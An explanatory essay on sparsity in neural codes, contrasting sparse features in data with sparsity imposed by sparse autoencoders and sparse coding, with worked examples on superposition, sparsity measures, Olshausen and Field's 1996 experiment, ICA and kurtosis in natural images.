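# Sparsity of features in the data versus sparsity imposed on a network's code

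## Three things that can be sparse: the world, the network and the fitted code

A set of numbers is sparse if most of them are zero, or close enough to zero to ignore. Sparsity is central to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand a trained neural network by examining the numbers inside it. Researchers in this field use the word "sparse" for three different sets of numbers: the properties of the network's inputs, the network's activity, and a description of that activity that a researcher computes afterwards. Any one of these can be sparse while another is dense.

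### Features, neurons and directions

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. The length of the list, m, is the layer's width, and each position in the list is a neuron.

A feature is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as "this text is in French". Its value is zero when the property is absent. Definitions vary, however. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from properties of the input but considers several working definitions without committing to one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure inside the network whose activation predicts a concept and causally influences it. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability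 Claims to Generalise* (2026), the word now most often refers to an element of the description fitted afterwards. Because "feature" is used for parts of the input, the network and the fitted description, it is easy to misapply a claim about one to another. Using the word only for properties of the input avoids this.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions vision-model neurons that respond to both poetry and dice. It also reports an attempt to have the language model GPT-4 explain the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older GPT-2 in a few words each. The explanation accounted for more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons.

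Interpretability researchers therefore look for features along directions. A direction is a fixed pattern over all the neurons of a layer, and a feature contributes its pattern to the activation vector in proportion to its value. In the notation of Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the activation vector is

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ = Wf,

where f lists the values of the n features, wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the matrix W holds the directions as its columns. The features themselves may be complicated functions of the input. Only the step from f to h is a plain weighted sum.

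That step is a hypothesis. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues tested it in *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) by adding an image network's activation vector for a picture of an elephant to its vector for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the vector for a picture containing both. Across ten such examples, the match was better than chance for the activations but not for the raw pixels. Ten examples are too few to establish a general law, and Barez and colleagues list representations that do not fit the linear hypothesis, but it holds well enough in enough cases to be the usual starting point.

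A neuron can be polysemantic even when features are not crowded. Shi and colleagues take two features that each have their own neuron and rotate the two feature directions by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back undoes the change. Crowding, called superposition, requires more features than dimensions, so that some directions have to overlap.

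### Codes and dictionaries

A code is the set of numbers by which a system represents an input. The activation vector h is one such code. A researcher can also fit a second code, z, to h itself, using a dictionary, which is a set of directions whose weighted sums reconstruct the activation vectors. The entries of z are the weights. The dictionary is overcomplete if it has more directions than h has entries. An overcomplete dictionary allows many exact codes for the same vector, so researchers usually choose one with few nonzero weights. Dictionary learning means finding both the directions and the sparse weights from the vectors h alone.

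The common tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to copy activation vectors from its input to its output through a middle layer. An ordinary autoencoder has a narrow middle layer, which forces it to compress. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains that the middle layer of a sparse autoencoder is much wider than the layer under study. A penalty on activity in the middle layer, or a hard limit on how many of its units may be active at once, stops the network from copying trivially. Each of these units, with its direction, is called a latent, and it may or may not match a feature of the network under study.

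### An example with four neurons

Take a layer of four neurons and eight features, with these directions:

| Feature of the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is in French | ½ | −½ | ½ | ½ |
| mentions a dog | ½ | ½ | −½ | ½ |
| contains a date | ½ | ½ | ½ | −½ |
| is computer code | ½ | −½ | −½ | −½ |
| is about cooking | −½ | −½ | ½ | ½ |
| is in verse | −½ | ½ | −½ | ½ |
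| is a legal text | −½ | ½ | ½ | −½ |
| mentions a river | −½ | −½ | −½ | −½ |

Suppose that every text has exactly one of these properties, that each property is equally common, and that a property has the value 2 when present. For a French sentence, f = (2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), which is sparse. The activation vector is twice the first row, h = (1, −1, 1, 1), which has no zeros. Every neuron is also at 1 or −1 for the other seven kinds of text. All four neurons are polysemantic. Neuron 1, for instance, is positive for French, dogs, dates and computer code.

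Now suppose that a researcher has the vectors h and has somehow arrived at the right eight directions. One exact code for (1, −1, 1, 1) puts a weight of 2 on the French direction and zero on the rest. Another takes the cooking direction once and subtracts the verse, legal and river directions. It also reproduces h without error, and as an account of a French sentence it is nonsense. A preference for few nonzero weights selects the first code, and z is then sparse again, with the same entries as f. (In practice the latents come in arbitrary order and without labels.)

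The recovery depends on how few features are present at once. If two can be present, a French poem and a recipe that mentions a dog both give h = (0, 0, 0, 2). Both interpretations use two directions with equal weights, so a preference for sparseness cannot distinguish them.

### Measuring sparseness

The simplest measure of sparsity is the number of nonzero entries, written ℓ⁰. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) describes its practical defects. A tiny value counts as much as a large one, so a little noise makes every vector look dense. Treating values below a threshold as zero helps, but the result then depends on the threshold. The count also stays the same when a nonzero entry shrinks slightly, so an optimization procedure has no gradient to follow.

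Most fitting methods use the sum of absolute values, ℓ¹, in its place. The French sentence shows why this works and a sum of squares would not:

| Numbers | Nonzero entries | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| feature values f | 1 of 8 | 2 | 4 | 0.875 |
| activation vector h | 4 of 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| sparse code z | 1 of 8 | 2 | 4 | 0.875 |
| the nonsense code for the same h | 4 of 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |

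The sum of squares is 4 for both codes. The sum of absolute values is half as large for the sparse one.

The sum is still an awkward measure, since doubling every entry doubles the sum but leaves the vector just as sparse. If the sum is used as a penalty, a sparse autoencoder could lower it by shrinking all its weights and lengthening its directions to compensate, without becoming any sparser. Barez and colleagues note that designers usually fix the length of the directions to prevent this. The Gini index in the last column, which economists use to measure income inequality, does not have this problem. It is 0 when all entries are equal in size and approaches 1 when only one of many entries is nonzero. Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures against six requirements, including that rescaling the vector should not change the result, and only the Gini index met all six.

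Two other measures describe a single quantity over many inputs. For a feature, the basic measure is p, the probability that it is nonzero on an input, which is 1/8 in the example. Some papers report S = 1 − p instead, so a high S means a rare feature.

The other is kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. A Gaussian variable has kurtosis 3, and a variable that is usually near one value but occasionally far from it has a higher kurtosis. Many authors subtract 3 so that the Gaussian's value is 0. A feature with one fixed value when present has kurtosis 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, or about 6 at p = 1/8 and 98 at p = 0.01. The neurons in the example, which take the values 1 and −1 equally often, have kurtosis 1, the lowest possible.

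Larger networks should look less extreme than that. Elhage and colleagues point out that a sum of many sparse variables tends toward a Gaussian, by the central limit theorem. Suppose a neuron adds up a thousand independent features with equal strength, each present on one input in a hundred. Each feature has a kurtosis of 98, but the neuron's kurtosis is about 3.1, close to the Gaussian value of 3.

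Kurtosis can also make a dense unit look sparse, because the formula gives the same score to a unit that is almost always on (p = 0.99) as to one that is almost always off (p = 0.01).

### Many inputs or many units

Measurements of sparseness can run along either side of a table with inputs as rows and units as columns. Lifetime sparseness concerns one column: does this unit respond to only a few inputs? Population sparseness concerns one row: are only a few units active on this input? A formula due to the neuroscientists Vinje and Gallant, as given in *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*, covers both cases. For N responses r₁, …, r_N,

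sparseness = (1 − (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)) / (1 − 1/N).

It is 0 when all the responses are equal and 1 when only one differs from zero.

A code can be sparse along its rows without being sparse along its columns. Suppose the same five of a hundred units fire equally on every one of a hundred inputs. Each row then scores 0.96, close to the maximum, but the five active units have a lifetime sparseness of 0, and the code carries no information about which input is present. *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* (Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno, 2021) calls this pattern pseudosparseness and measures it by the average correlation between the population's responses to different stimuli. A code that used unrelated sets of neurons for different stimuli would score 0. The paper reports values from 0.59 to 0.98 in recordings from macaque cortex.

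For the opposite case, let all hundred units fire together on the same five inputs and stay silent on the other ninety-five. Every unit now has a lifetime sparseness of 0.96, but the population sparseness on those five inputs is 0 because every unit fires. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, use perfectly correlated units like these to show that selective units do not guarantee a sparse code. They add that for units that are either on or off, the average fraction of activity is the same whether one averages over units or over inputs. That average is 5 percent in both codes, so it cannot distinguish them.

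Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, trace much confusion to the use of "sparse" as both a relative and an absolute term. Once a measure is chosen, one can say definitively whether network A is sparser than network B, but whether network A is sparse still depends on the threshold one picks.

The same two readings apply to features. The probability p is a lifetime quantity and doesn't determine how many features occur together. If a thousand features each have p = 0.01 and occur independently, about ten are present on a typical input. If they always occur together, p is unchanged, but one input in a hundred contains all thousand. Elhage and colleagues make the features in their basic experiments independent, so features that are rare across inputs also occur few at a time. Real features occur in groups, such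 as French words with French place names, so a low p doesn't guarantee that few are present at once.

### The question of sparse structure

Elhage and colleagues observe that neuroscientists and interpretability researchers apply sparse coding in opposite directions. In neuroscience, the neurons are usually the sparse code for an image or sound. Interpretability researchers instead take dense data from the neurons and build a sparse code for it. When neuroscientists find that few neurons fire at once, they can at least suggest that this saves the brain energy.

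An ordinary language model is trained to predict the next word, and its objective typically contains no term that penalizes active neurons. The sparse autoencoder fitted afterwards does have such a penalty or an equivalent limit, so it will produce a more or less sparse z from whatever vectors it receives. The sparseness of z alone is therefore poor evidence that f was sparse. It also remains to be explained why the network's dense activations should contain any sparse structure if nothing in its training rewarded sparseness.

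## Sparse coding: a penalty that is also an assumption about the world

Sparse coding is a form of dictionary learning that comes from vision research. In the primary visual cortex of mammals, neurons called simple cells each respond to one region of the visual field, the cell's receptive field. These receptive fields are localized (they cover a small area), oriented (the cell responds best to an edge at one particular angle) and bandpass (the cell responds to detail of a certain coarseness, but not to patterns that are much finer or coarser). Several groups had run learning algorithms on photographs to try to produce such receptive fields, but none had obtained a full set. In 1996, Olshausen and Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* tested the proposal that an algorithm would produce them if it only had to describe natural images accurately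 and sparsely.

### The objective

Let x be the list of pixel values in a small patch of a photograph. Olshausen and Field model the patch as a weighted sum z₁d₁ + … + zₙdₙ. Each direction dᵢ is itself a small picture, and the weights zᵢ, or coefficients, form the code. The arithmetic is the same as for activation vectors, with pixels in place of neurons. The aim is to make this cost small:

E = ‖x − (z₁d₁ + … + zₙdₙ)‖² + λ[c(z₁) + … + c(zₙ)]

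The first term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over the pixels. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted against the error by a positive number λ. For the function c, Olshausen and Field tried |z|, log(1 + z²) and −exp(−z²), with qualitatively similar results. All three give a lower penalty when activity is concentrated in one coefficient than when it is spread over several. With log(1 + z²), for example, the values of c sum to 0.69 for the code (1, 0) and to 0.81 for the code (0.71, 0.71), which has the same Euclidean length.

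In a case with one pixel and one coefficient, the penalty pulls the coefficient toward zero. Suppose the pixel has the value 2, the direction has length 1, and c(z) = |z| with λ = 1. The objective to minimize is then (2 − z)² + |z|. The penalty lowers the best z from 2 to 1.5, where the slope of the objective, −2(2 − z) + 1 for positive z, is zero. This change raises the squared error by 0.25 and reduces the penalty by 0.5.

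If the pixel has the value 0.4, the slope just above zero is −0.8 + 1 = 0.2. Any activity at all raises the cost, so the best z is exactly 0. In general this penalty moves a coefficient toward zero by λ/2 and silences it if it starts out closer to zero than that. Other penalties behave differently:

| Pixel value | Best z with penalty \|z\| | with log(1 + z²) | with z² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
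| 2 | 1.5 | 1.54 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.90 | 5 |

The squared penalty halves every coefficient, so it doesn't make the code sparser. The logarithmic penalty nearly halves the small value and barely changes the large one, but it doesn't produce exact zeros. Olshausen and Field used it for their main experiment, so their codes are sparse in the sense that many entries are near zero. The absolute-value penalty does produce exact zeros, but it makes every remaining coefficient too small.

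### Inferring the code, then updating the dictionary

Neither the codes nor the dictionary are known at the start, so the algorithm works on them in turn.

With the dictionary fixed, sparse coding looks for the coefficients that minimize E for one patch. *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996), a companion paper, describes this step as the activity of a small network with one unit per direction. The patch excites each unit according to how well the patch matches the unit's direction. Other active units inhibit it in proportion to the overlap between their directions and its own, and the penalty pulls it toward zero. The coefficients settle where these influences balance.

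The inhibition matters most when directions overlap. If two directions match an edge in the patch, the better match accounts for most of the edge, leaving little for the other to represent. Olshausen and Field's longer treatment, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), concentrates on overcomplete dictionaries, where such overlap is unavoidable. The sparse code uses only the directions needed for a given image. As a result, a unit's response is no longer a weighted sum of the pixels, although the reconstruction is still a weighted sum of the directions.

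Next, the algorithm holds the coefficients fixed and improves the dictionary. It subtracts the reconstruction from the patch to get the residual, multiplies the residual by zᵢ, averages the result over many patches, and adds a small multiple of that average to dᵢ. Each direction therefore changes most in response to errors made while its unit was active.

Without a constraint on length, this rule makes the directions longer and the weights smaller. In the one-pixel case the residual is 0.5 and the coefficient is 1.5, so the update lengthens the direction, and so does the next one. Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, notes that the directions would grow without bound and concedes that the remedy, a separate rule to control their length, is rather ad hoc. In the 1996 experiments, that rule adjusted each direction's length so that all coefficients kept the same variance.

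Over many rounds, the dictionary moves toward directions whose small coefficients the penalty can suppress with the least damage to the reconstruction.

### The 1996 experiment

Olshausen and Field first tested the algorithm on artificial images whose structure they knew. They built one set from a few active pixels, another from a few gratings (patterns of parallel stripes), and a third from a few overlapping Gabor functions, which are short striped patches that fade out at the edges. Starting from random directions, the algorithm recovered the components from all three sets. The penalty in these tests, −exp(−z²), did not match the exponential distribution of the active pixels' strengths, so recovery didn't depend on getting the penalty's exact shape right.

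For the main experiment they took ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. They filtered the photographs to even out the strength of coarse and fine detail and to remove the very finest. From these they drew patches of 16 by 16 pixels and fitted 192 directions, again from a random start, updating the dictionary after every 100 patches. It settled after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches. (By a raw count, 192 directions for 256 pixels is not overcomplete, though the filtering leaves fewer than 256 dimensions with much signal in them.)

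Nearly all the learned directions were localized, and the exceptions captured very coarse detail. The directions were also oriented and bandpass, and together they covered the range of positions, angles and scales. On average, a direction responded to a band of spatial frequencies 1.1 octaves wide and was 1.3 times as long as it was wide. For simple cells, the band is about 1.5 octaves wide and the length is about twice the width, so the match is good, but the learned shapes are somewhat stubby.

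The experiment also roughly separates the sparseness due to the penalty from the sparseness due to learning. With the random starting directions and the same penalty, the coefficients had a kurtosis of 7.0, well above a Gaussian's, which Olshausen and Field attribute to the penalty. After learning, the kurtosis was 20, and the average entropy of a coefficient, a measure of how unpredictable its value is, had fallen from 4.6 to 4.0 bits. The penalty can thus make a code fairly sparse even when the dictionary is unrelated to the images, but fitting the dictionary to the images allows a much sparser code.

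### Compact codes and sparse codes

Two years earlier, Field's *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?* (1994) had argued that sparseness was the right objective for such a model. The popular alternative was a compact code, which describes the data with as few units as possible for a given error. Principal component analysis produces such codes. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The last few directions account for little of the variation, so dropping them adds little error.

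A sparse distributed code, in Field's terms, has at least as many units as the data have dimensions. All units are equally likely to respond across the whole class of images, but each has a low probability of responding to any particular image. Field describes this as turning the redundancy of the images into redundancy in the firing pattern. A sparse code therefore reduces the number of active units, while a compact code reduces the total number of units.

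A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose the data consist of four equally common points: (1.6, 1.2), (1.6, −1.2), and their negatives. The principal components are the horizontal and vertical axes, with variances of 2.56 and 1.44, and the point (1.6, 1.2) has coefficients of 1.6 and 1.2 on them. If the code uses the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) instead, the same point has the code (2, 0), and every other point also has one coefficient of size 2 and one of zero.

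A compact code with one unit would keep the horizontal axis and retain 64 percent of the variance. But it would give (1.6, 1.2) and (1.6, −1.2) the same code, although they come from different directions. In *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning*, Graham uses a diagram from Field's paper to make the similar point that principal axes can capture the spread of sparse data without lining up with its structure.

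Principal component analysis uses only the variances of single variables and the correlations between pairs. In *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001) explain that these are enough to find independent axes when the data are Gaussian, but often not when they aren't. Photographs are far from Gaussian. When Olshausen and Field computed principal components for patches of natural scenes, the components were not localized, and most resembled no known receptive field. The components looked identical for images that had the same strength of coarse and fine detail but no edges, because the alignment of that detail had been scrambled.

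### The penalty as a prior

So far the penalty has been a requirement on the code, but the same formula also follows from a hypothesis about how images arise. Olshausen and Field credit George Harpur with pointing this out. Their 1997 paper recast the method in these terms, and Olshausen gives the derivation.

Suppose each patch arises in two stages. First, every cause i takes a strength zᵢ, independently of the others, from a probability distribution proportional to exp(−βc(z)). This distribution is the prior, and the number β sets how tightly it concentrates around zero. Second, the directions add up with these strengths, and each pixel receives Gaussian noise of variance σ². The joint probability of a patch and its causes is then proportional to

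exp(−‖x − (z₁d₁ + … + zₙdₙ)‖² / 2σ²) × exp(−β[c(z₁) + … + c(zₙ)]).

Taking the logarithm, changing its sign and multiplying by 2σ² gives, up to a constant,

‖x − (z₁d₁ + … + zₙdₙ)‖² + 2σ²β[c(z₁) + … + c(zₙ)].

This is the cost E, with λ = 2σ²β. The squared error comes from the assumption of Gaussian noise, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the prior. The code with the lowest cost is therefore the most probable set of causes for the patch, provided the hypothesis is true and the dictionary is right.

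The value 1.5 from the one-pixel case can now be interpreted as the most probable strength of a cause. Suppose the noise variance is ½ and the prior is exp(−|z|), again up to a constant. For a pixel value of 2, the most probable strength is 1.5, because weak causes are more common than strong ones and some of the 2 is probably noise. For a pixel value of 0.4, the most probable strength is zero. Under these assumptions, the shrinkage that looked like an unwanted side effect of the penalty is a sensible correction.

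Each choice of c implies a different prior. The penalty |z| corresponds to a prior that falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, and log(1 + z²) to a Cauchy distribution, which has heavier tails. The squared penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior, under which no cause is sparse. The third function that Olshausen and Field tried, −exp(−z²), gives a curve that levels off at a positive height for large z. The area under this curve is infinite, so it isn't a proper probability distribution unless one limits the range of z.

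Learning the dictionary can also be interpreted probabilistically, as finding the dictionary under which the observed photographs would have been most probable. Computing that probability exactly requires adding up the contributions of all possible codes for every patch, which is intractable. Olshausen shows that the 1996 algorithm uses only the single best code for each patch, an approximation that is reasonable when the noise is small.

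### How good the assumption is

The prior is also a hypothesis about photographs, so it can be right or wrong. Olshausen and Field conjecture that natural images have "sparse structure", meaning that a few descriptors out of a large set are enough to describe any one image.

Some evidence for the conjecture involves no penalty. Simoncelli and Olshausen describe measurements from the late 1980s in which researchers applied oriented bandpass filters to photographs. Each output was a fixed weighted sum of pixels, so no penalty pushed it toward zero. The distribution of outputs still had a sharp peak at zero and much longer tails than a Gaussian. In Field's measurements on 55 natural scenes, kurtosis was highest for filters whose bandwidths matched those of cells in the visual cortex.

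The assumption that the causes are independent is less accurate. Simoncelli and Olshausen point out that objects in a scene mostly hide one another, and light from a hidden object does not add to the light from the object in front. They also show that when one filter responds strongly, its neighbor's response varies more widely, even though the two responses are uncorrelated. No further weighted sum of the pixels removes this dependence. When causes are not independent, a code can have many active entries at once even if each cause is rare, as when features occur in groups.

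The conjecture may also hold for one collection of images and fail for another. In *Sparse coding in practice*, Chennubhotla and Jepson report negative results from using sparse coding to extract structure at multiple scales from images of faces and of a gesturing hand.

The priors also differ from the usual picture of a feature as exactly zero on most inputs. Under an exponential prior, a cause is almost never exactly zero, and its strength is usually small and occasionally large. The code contains zeros because the algorithm returns the single most probable value. Kurtosis does not distinguish the two cases well, since it is 6 for the two-sided exponential and about the same for the features in the four-neuron example.

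A more practical weakness is that Olshausen and Field chose the strength of the prior rather than estimating it from the photographs. Olshausen proposes fitting β to the data, separately for each cause, but warns that the algorithm's approximation may bias the fit toward flat, uninformative priors, because these allow perfect reconstruction. The number of active entries in the final code therefore depends partly on the images and partly on the chosen λ. The same is true when researchers apply dictionary learning to a network's activations.

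### Reasons for a sparse code in any world

One could also want a sparse code without assuming anything about images. The best-known reason is to save energy. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, estimated how much activity the human cortex's energy supply can support. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses, or spikes, each of which uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier. Lennie took the cortex's total energy consumption from measurements of its glucose use and subtracted the energy used for everything other than spikes, such as maintaining the cells and their resting voltages. The remainder supports an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. Under extreme assumptions that all reduce the energy needed per spike, the figure rises only to 0.94.

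A neuron that sends a strong signal fires at about 50 spikes per second, and the cortex has enough energy for at most one neuron in 312 to do so at any moment. Lennie also put these estimates of energy use into earlier models of the most energy-efficient code and found that between 1 and 4 percent of the neurons in a group should be active. The cortex does not have enough energy for even 3 percent of all its neurons to be active at once.

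None of these calculations uses any fact about images, so they would come out the same if the eyes saw only random noise. On this account, λ is the amount of accuracy worth giving up to save one unit of activity. The value 1.5 in the one-pixel case is then an approximation to 2 that uses less activity, and there is no reason to consider it a better estimate of anything.

Saving energy is also a weak constraint on which code to use. A pseudosparse code, in which the same few neurons always fire, uses little energy, and a code in which no neurons fire uses even less. The reconstruction term in E rules out both.

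An energy limit can produce the same distribution of responses as a sparse prior. Simoncelli and Olshausen note that if a neuron's average response is fixed, an exponential distribution of responses carries the most information. A neuron's responses could thus be exponentially distributed because they match an exponentially distributed cause, or because they make the best use of limited energy. Separately, researchers dispute whether sparse responses in the brain reveal a coding goal at all.

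Ease of readout is another reason. In a local code each unit stands for one item and only one unit is active at a time. In a dense code about half of the units are active. Olshausen, in *Things we think we know, and things we should know*, compares these with sparse codes by the number of patterns they can form and the difficulty of reading them. Földiák, in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, compares them on several further properties. For 100 units that are either on or off, the comparison looks like this:

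| Code | Possible patterns | Memory capacity | Speed of learning | Generalization | Items at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| local, 1 active | 100 | limited | very fast | none | unlimited |
| sparse, 5 active | about 75 million | high | fast | good | several |
| dense, any number active | about 10³⁰ | low | slow | good | one |

The dense code can form by far the most patterns, but a later stage needs input from many units to identify what a pattern represents. Graham and Field (2009), in *Natural Images*, give the example of learning that two objects often occur together. If one neuron represents each object, strengthening the connection between the two neurons is enough. If the relative activity of 100 neurons identifies an object, the system has to learn a far more complex association. Rolls and Treves (1990), in *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative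 neuronal networks*, find that sparse codes can also increase the number of patterns some associative networks store, and examine how far this holds for different kinds of network.

A sparser code isn't always better for these purposes. Graham and Field point out that a strictly sparse code, with a separate neuron for every object, would need too many neurons and wouldn't help a system recognize an object under new lighting or from a new position.

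Energy and memory capacity are reasons to use a sparse code, but they aren't evidence that images have sparse causes. The filter measurements are evidence about images, though they don't show by themselves that a brain or a network should use a sparse code. The argument from easier readout depends partly on the images. Having few active units makes any pattern simpler to store and associate. But a later stage can detect an edge from one unit only if that unit corresponds to edges, and a sparsity penalty can produce such a unit only if edges are among the sparse causes of the images.

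When a feature is common, demanding a sparse code leads to a different code than assuming that features are sparse in the data. Graham and Field consider a system with as many neurons as features, and suggest matching each neuron to one feature. Each neuron's activity then has the same distribution as its feature, sparse or not. A neuron matched to a feature present in 60 percent of images would be active 60 percent of the time. Having the neuron signal the feature's absence instead would save energy, since the feature is absent from only 40 percent of images.

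## Does a sparse response show a coding goal or a property of the images?

Models of simple cells, and some brain recordings, show responses that are near zero for most images and occasionally very strong. Either sparseness is a goal of the visual system's code, or natural images produce sparse responses in almost any reasonable filter. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, pointed out that an optimal code depends on both the goal of the code and the statistics of the input. The easiest way to separate the two is to start with data that have no sparse structure.

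### The rotation argument

Let the data be x = Wf, where the columns of W are the directions and f lists the strengths of n causes. Suppose that the causes are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. (Equal variances are no real restriction, since the lengths of the directions can absorb any difference.) Let R be a rotation, a matrix that turns vectors without changing their lengths. Multiplying R by its transpose Rᵀ gives the identity matrix, so

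x = Wf = WRRᵀf = (WR)(Rᵀf).

The same data are therefore also weighted sums of the directions in WR, with strengths g = Rᵀf. These new strengths are as plausible as the old ones. The probability density of f is

p(f) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−‖f‖²/2),

which depends only on the length of f, and a rotation preserves length. So g has the same distribution as f, and its entries are again independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. A world with the dictionary W and a world with the dictionary WR produce identically distributed data, and no method can tell them apart, however much data it has.

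For example, suppose an image has two pixels, and one cause brightens the left pixel while the other brightens the right. If the causes are Gaussian, a plot of the two pixel values is a round cloud. The plot would be the same round cloud if one cause brightened both pixels and the other brightened the left pixel and darkened the right.

Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer (2009), in *Natural Image Statistics*, reach the same conclusion by counting. Once the means are known, Gaussian data contain no information beyond their variances and covariances. With 100 variables there are 5,050 of these, but W has 10,000 unknown entries. The difference, 4,950, is the number of angles needed to specify a rotation in 100 dimensions.

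### How non-Gaussian causes fix the rotation

Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers causes by assuming they aren't Gaussian. Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, gives three conditions: the causes are independent, their distributions are non-Gaussian, and W is square and invertible. The data then determine W and the causes, except for the order, sign and scale of the causes. The third condition rules out overcomplete dictionaries, although it can be relaxed.

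Most ICA algorithms first whiten the data, which means transforming them so that all variables are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Only a rotation then remains to be found, and the algorithm looks for the one that makes the outputs as non-Gaussian as possible.

This works because mixing independent causes brings them closer to a Gaussian. Suppose that two causes have variance 1 and the same excess kurtosis k (kurtosis minus 3). An output that mixes them with weights cos θ and sin θ has excess kurtosis k(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). For three kinds of cause, this gives:

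| Cause | At the true direction | Rotated by 22.5° | Rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| two-sided exponential | 3 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or −1, equally likely | −2 | −1.5 | −1 |

For exponential and two-valued causes, the value is furthest from zero at the true direction. For Gaussian causes, it is the same at every angle, as follows from the rotation argument.

The two-valued causes also show that looking for sparseness can lead to the wrong directions. Each data point has the strengths (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) or (−1, −1), so both causes are always active. After a rotation by 45 degrees, every point has one coordinate of size 1.41 and one of zero. The sum of absolute values falls from 2 to 1.41, so a sparsity penalty is lower for the rotated code. But the rotated coordinates aren't independent, since one is zero whenever the other isn't. ICA can find the right directions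 by looking for distributions that are either more or less sparse than a Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues therefore treat sparse coding as a special case of ICA, suited to data whose causes are sparse.

Finding a non-Gaussian direction can take a lot of data. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, studied d-dimensional data that were Gaussian in every direction but one. Efficient algorithms need at least on the order of d² samples to find that direction, and FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm, needs on the order of d⁴. For d = 100, those figures are ten thousand and a hundred million, ignoring constant factors. On patches of real photographs, the number of samples FastICA needed grew only as d². Ricci and colleagues attribute this to how strongly non-Gaussian the photographs are.

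### A sparse code from data without sparse causes

A sparsity penalty produces a sparse code even when the data are Gaussian. In the one-pixel case with the penalty |z|, λ = 1, and a Gaussian pixel value with variance 1, the code is zero whenever the pixel is within 0.5 of zero, which happens on 38 percent of inputs. The code's kurtosis is 5.5, compared with 3 for the pixel. Doubling λ raises the share of zeros to 68 percent and the kurtosis to 11.9.

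When an algorithm fits a sparse code to many whitened Gaussian variables, none of the code's sparseness comes from the data. Rotating the whole fitted dictionary leaves its average loss unchanged, so its final orientation depends on where the algorithm started. The concern that sparseness can come from the method rather than the data later led researchers to fit sparse autoencoders to networks with random weights.

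A better test is whether some dictionaries give sparser codes than others under the same penalty. This was true for photographs in Olshausen and Field's work, where the codes became much sparser once the dictionary had adapted to the images. Even the sparseness before learning, which they attributed to the penalty, may come partly from the images. *Receptive Field Formation in Natural Scene Environments* notes some indication that the responses of random local filters to natural images already have somewhat longer tails than a Gaussian.

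### Contrast and kurtosis in natural images

Hyvärinen and colleagues applied ICA to 50,000 image patches of 32 by 32 pixels and obtained localized, oriented features much like those of sparse coding. Nearly all the components were sparse. The main exception was the average brightness of a patch, whose distribution is often close to uniform, with a kurtosis of about 1.8. Researchers usually remove the average brightness before the analysis. If they don't, maximizing the sparseness of every component gives misleading results.

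Part of the reason for the sparseness is that contrast varies across a photograph. A patch of blue sky has almost none, and a patch of foliage has a lot. Hyvärinen and colleagues model a filter's response as s = gd, where g is Gaussian with variance 1 and d is an independent, non-negative number for the local contrast. Since the average of g⁴ is 3, the kurtosis of s is

3 × (mean of d⁴) / (mean of d²)².

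The kurtosis is greater than 3 unless d is constant. If half of the patches are blank (d = 0) and the rest have d = 1, it is 6. If three quarters are blank, it is 12.

Filter responses can be heavy-tailed even when the images contain no edges or other shapes. Suppose each patch is whitened Gaussian noise multiplied by its own contrast. All filters of a given length then have the same heavy-tailed response distribution, so no rotation of the filters gives sparser responses than another. The data are non-Gaussian, but ICA can't recover directions from them because the contrast shared across a patch makes the causes dependent. High kurtosis is therefore not enough to show that the data have sparse causes.

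A 1996 paper objected on these grounds to the search for filters with "interesting" responses. For filters that ignore uniform brightness, variation in local contrast alone predicted the distribution of responses well, including its kurtosis. Maximizing kurtosis also produced filters unlike those in the visual system. By this measure, the best center-surround filter was as small as possible, and the best oriented filters were always vertical. Of all the filters tested, the one with the highest kurtosis took the difference between two neighboring pixels, and it had the worst signal-to-noise ratio. On this view, the brain might still use a sparse code, but high kurtosis is weak evidence for one, and explaining receptive fields requires other constraints.

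*Receptive Field Formation in Natural Scene Environments* defends the search for non-Gaussian responses by arguing that some directions are further from Gaussian than random ones and still contain interesting structure. This answers the claim that contrast explains everything, but it doesn't address the complaint about two-pixel filters.

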